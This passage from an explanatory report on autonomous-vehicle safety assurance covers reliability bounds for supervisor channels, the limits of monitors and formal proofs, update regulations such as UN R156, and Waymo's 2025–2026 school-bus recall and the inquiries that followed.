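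Here, though, the 1% is the chance that the supervisor in every car has a flaw. In the worst case such a supervisor would catch nothing, and the whole fleet would fail at 100 times the target rate. The average over both possibilities is still 10⁻⁸, but a regulator might reasonably reject a 1% chance of that outcome.

Littlewood and Rushby consider values of p_B between 1% and 0.01% credible for suitable software, but note that nobody has much experience of estimating it. Either estimate can also be wrong, so they cite the rule "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If a developer is 95% confident that f_A is below one in a million and 95% confident that p_B is below 1%, the rule supports only 90% confidence that their product is below 10⁻⁸.

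Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later extended the method in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand* to "quasi-perfect" channels, whose chance of failing is too small to matter in practice.

### What perfection leaves out

The bound is only useful if M is very small. If a lidar that both channels use fails dangerously once in 10 million hours, M alone is ten times the target. The developer needs a separate argument about false alarms, since a supervisor that never misses a danger may still brake too often. If assessors find any fault in the supervisor, they must drop the claim that it is perfect.

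Littlewood and Rushby also stress that a perfect monitor is only as good as the properties it checks. In 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main displays went blank. A monitor had triggered a reset because it treated roll rates above 40 degrees a second as faulty data. The aircraft was actually rolling that fast, so the monitor's specification was wrong, even though the monitor followed it exactly.

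This limitation is serious for road vehicles because engineers might be able to show that the logic for comparing a stopping distance with a gap is perfect, but they can't show that a lidar detects every pedestrian. Littlewood and Rushby say that perfection is the wrong concept for the match between a monitored property and the outside world, because the match is better in some situations than in others. Engineers can only measure how reliable the match is. If the lidar misses pedestrians in heavy spray, and a new nominal channel also does worse in spray, the car becomes more dangerous even though the supervisor's logic has no flaw.

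### Guarantees that hold for any driving software

Terrosi and colleagues tested a monitor without any guarantee, so a defender of supervision can reply that a monitor with a proven guarantee would have done better. The detection guarantee of Perception Simplex depends on the lidar, and its safe speed also depends on the brakes. Retraining Apollo doesn't change the lidar or the brakes, so the proof still holds for the next version.

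Even so, some of the protection depends on the nominal channel. Perception Simplex releases the brakes once Apollo detects the obstacle, so it would give less protection against a new version of Apollo that detected more obstacles but planned worse. Synergistic Simplex also uses the nominal channel's lane detection, so engineers would have to recheck that detection after retraining it. A supervisor that used no nominal outputs and kept checking the car's path would avoid both problems, but it would probably cause more false alarms.

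A guarantee also covers only some hazards. Suppose a supervisor protects the car perfectly from stationary obstacles but does nothing about cut-ins, crossing pedestrians or red lights. The nominal channel then has to meet the target of 10⁻⁸ for those hazards by itself, and showing this through road testing still takes 300 million hours of driving. The developer can spend less time on stationary obstacles before each release, but needs just as much driving for the other hazards.

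Formal proofs can shorten assurance further by letting engineers check parts of the car separately. In *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases*, Krook, Selvaraj and colleagues (2022) split an ADS into components that sense, plan and act. They write a precise specification for each and prove that the car is safe if every component meets its specification and the assumptions about the ODD are correct. If a release changes only the sensing component, engineers can check that component alone, sometimes by replaying recorded data instead of driving the car again.

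In their example, the car may hit a pedestrian at more than 40 km/h at most once in a billion hours. They assume that on a 50 km/h urban road, a pedestrian appears in the car's path once in 1,000 hours. The car may therefore fail in at most one in a million of these encounters.

Showing this requires about 3 million encounters without a failure, which would take 3 billion hours of ordinary driving. But a test of pedestrian detection can also use people on the pavement, and a city car passes thousands of them a day, so the test could be far shorter. Engineers would need evidence that the detector works as well for someone running out from behind a van as for someone walking along the pavement. They would also need fresh recordings from time to time, because a developer who keeps improving the software on the same test data will eventually get better results in the test than on the road.

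### What regulators and standards ask for at each update

None of the main regulations and standards lets a developer reduce testing by a fixed amount because a vehicle has a supervisor. They mostly require the developer to work out what an update affects and produce evidence to match.

UN Regulation 156 has covered software updates since 2021 in countries that apply it. Manufacturers need an audited process for managing updates. Before each update, they must assess whether it affects any system the authorities have approved or any other system needed for safe operation, and whether it adds or changes functions. If an update affects an approved characteristic, the manufacturer may need a new or extended approval.

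A separate supervisor could make this assessment easier. If the update leaves the supervisor's code, sensors and computer unchanged, the manufacturer can show more easily that the supervisor still does what the authorities approved. But the results from Terrosi and colleagues mean that unchanged code isn't enough to show that the supervisor's coverage is still the same.

WP.29, the UN forum that adopts vehicle regulations, was due to vote in June 2026 on a regulation for complete automated driving systems. The draft combined a safety case with an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, physical tests and monitoring of cars in service. This would suit a developer who relies on a supervisor, because the supervisor's record on the road could become part of the evidence. The developer would still need a safety case for a new version.

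Two voluntary documents follow the same approach. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles, from training data to monitoring after release. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, is built around a safety case that the developer updates as the product and the evidence change. Both would require evidence for a claim such as "the supervisor catches 99% of dangerous failures", and retraining the nominal channel would be a reason to re-examine that claim.

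In *Safety Assurance Concepts for Automated Driving Systems*, Ballingall, Sarvi and Sweatman (2020) found support among researchers for assurance throughout a vehicle's life, including monitoring and verification at runtime. They also warned that existing rules might restrict systems that keep learning in service.

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so a robotaxi company needs no federal approval before it releases an update. NHTSA can investigate afterwards and require a recall if it finds a safety defect. Inadequate testing may therefore only become clear once the update is in use on the road.

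### Waymo's school-bus update

Waymo's problems with school buses began with an update. In 2025, some of its cars stopped or slowed for a school bus and then drove past it while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still extended. American drivers generally have to stop for these signals because children may be crossing the road.

Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software had long included a feature to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and that feature had not caused this problem before. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. The software then sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on. A change elsewhere in the software had made the old feature dangerous, and a monitor's coverage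 can fall in the same way even if nobody changes the monitor.

Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September and recorded the first known incident on 22 September. Its engineers identified the problem in October and updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, and no collisions.

Road testing might miss such a rare fault. According to NHTSA, Waymo's fleet was driving about 2 million miles a week in October 2025, so those 12 citations came in roughly 14 million miles, or one in every 1.2 million. Testers would have had to drive about 3.6 million miles with the new release to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault this rare. To show that the update had cut the rate to a tenth, they would have needed about 36 million miles without an incident, which would take the whole fleet 18 weeks. Waymo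 began deploying the update six days after deciding to, so its evidence must have come mainly from other kinds of testing.

A supervisor that only prevented collisions would probably not have intervened. Waymo reported that the systems for detecting and avoiding people kept working while the cars passed the buses. But a child can run out from behind a bus too late for any car to stop. A separate check that the car was obeying the traffic rule could have kept it stationary while the stop arm was out, if the check could recognise the arm. It could also have exposed the fault in simulation, before the release reached the road.

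The incidents continued after the update. Waymo believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses, but the Austin school district reported five more incidents in November (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). By January the district had counted 24 violations in all (Ekbatani, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, 2026).

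At least one of the later incidents followed a remote assistant's mistake. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how a Waymo stopped for a bus in Austin on 12 January and asked a remote assistant whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, as did five human drivers.

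In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the update had fixed the defect. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo said the update was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

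The query is not a finding that the update failed, and the timing of the incidents is weaker evidence of failure than it seems. The faulty release was in wide use for only about nine weeks before Waymo finished replacing it, and the query came almost a year later. Suppose there were 12 incidents in those nine weeks and the update cut the weekly rate by three quarters. The roughly 40 school weeks that followed would still produce 13 more incidents, more than half the total. To judge the update, NHTSA needs the number of incidents per school-bus encounter before and after it, and the cause of each incident.

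While engineers work on a fix, a company can also restrict where its cars drive. Earlier in 2026, Waymo recalled its software because cars could enter closed construction zones on freeways and continue at speed. NHTSA noted that Waymo had limited freeway driving while it developed a remedy. Such a limit works like a restricted domain for the whole fleet. It reduces the danger immediately and gives engineers more time to test the new version. But it only helps with problems the company already knows about, and even a known problem can be hard to eliminate. In November, Waymo issued another recall, over closed freeway lanes, that covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).
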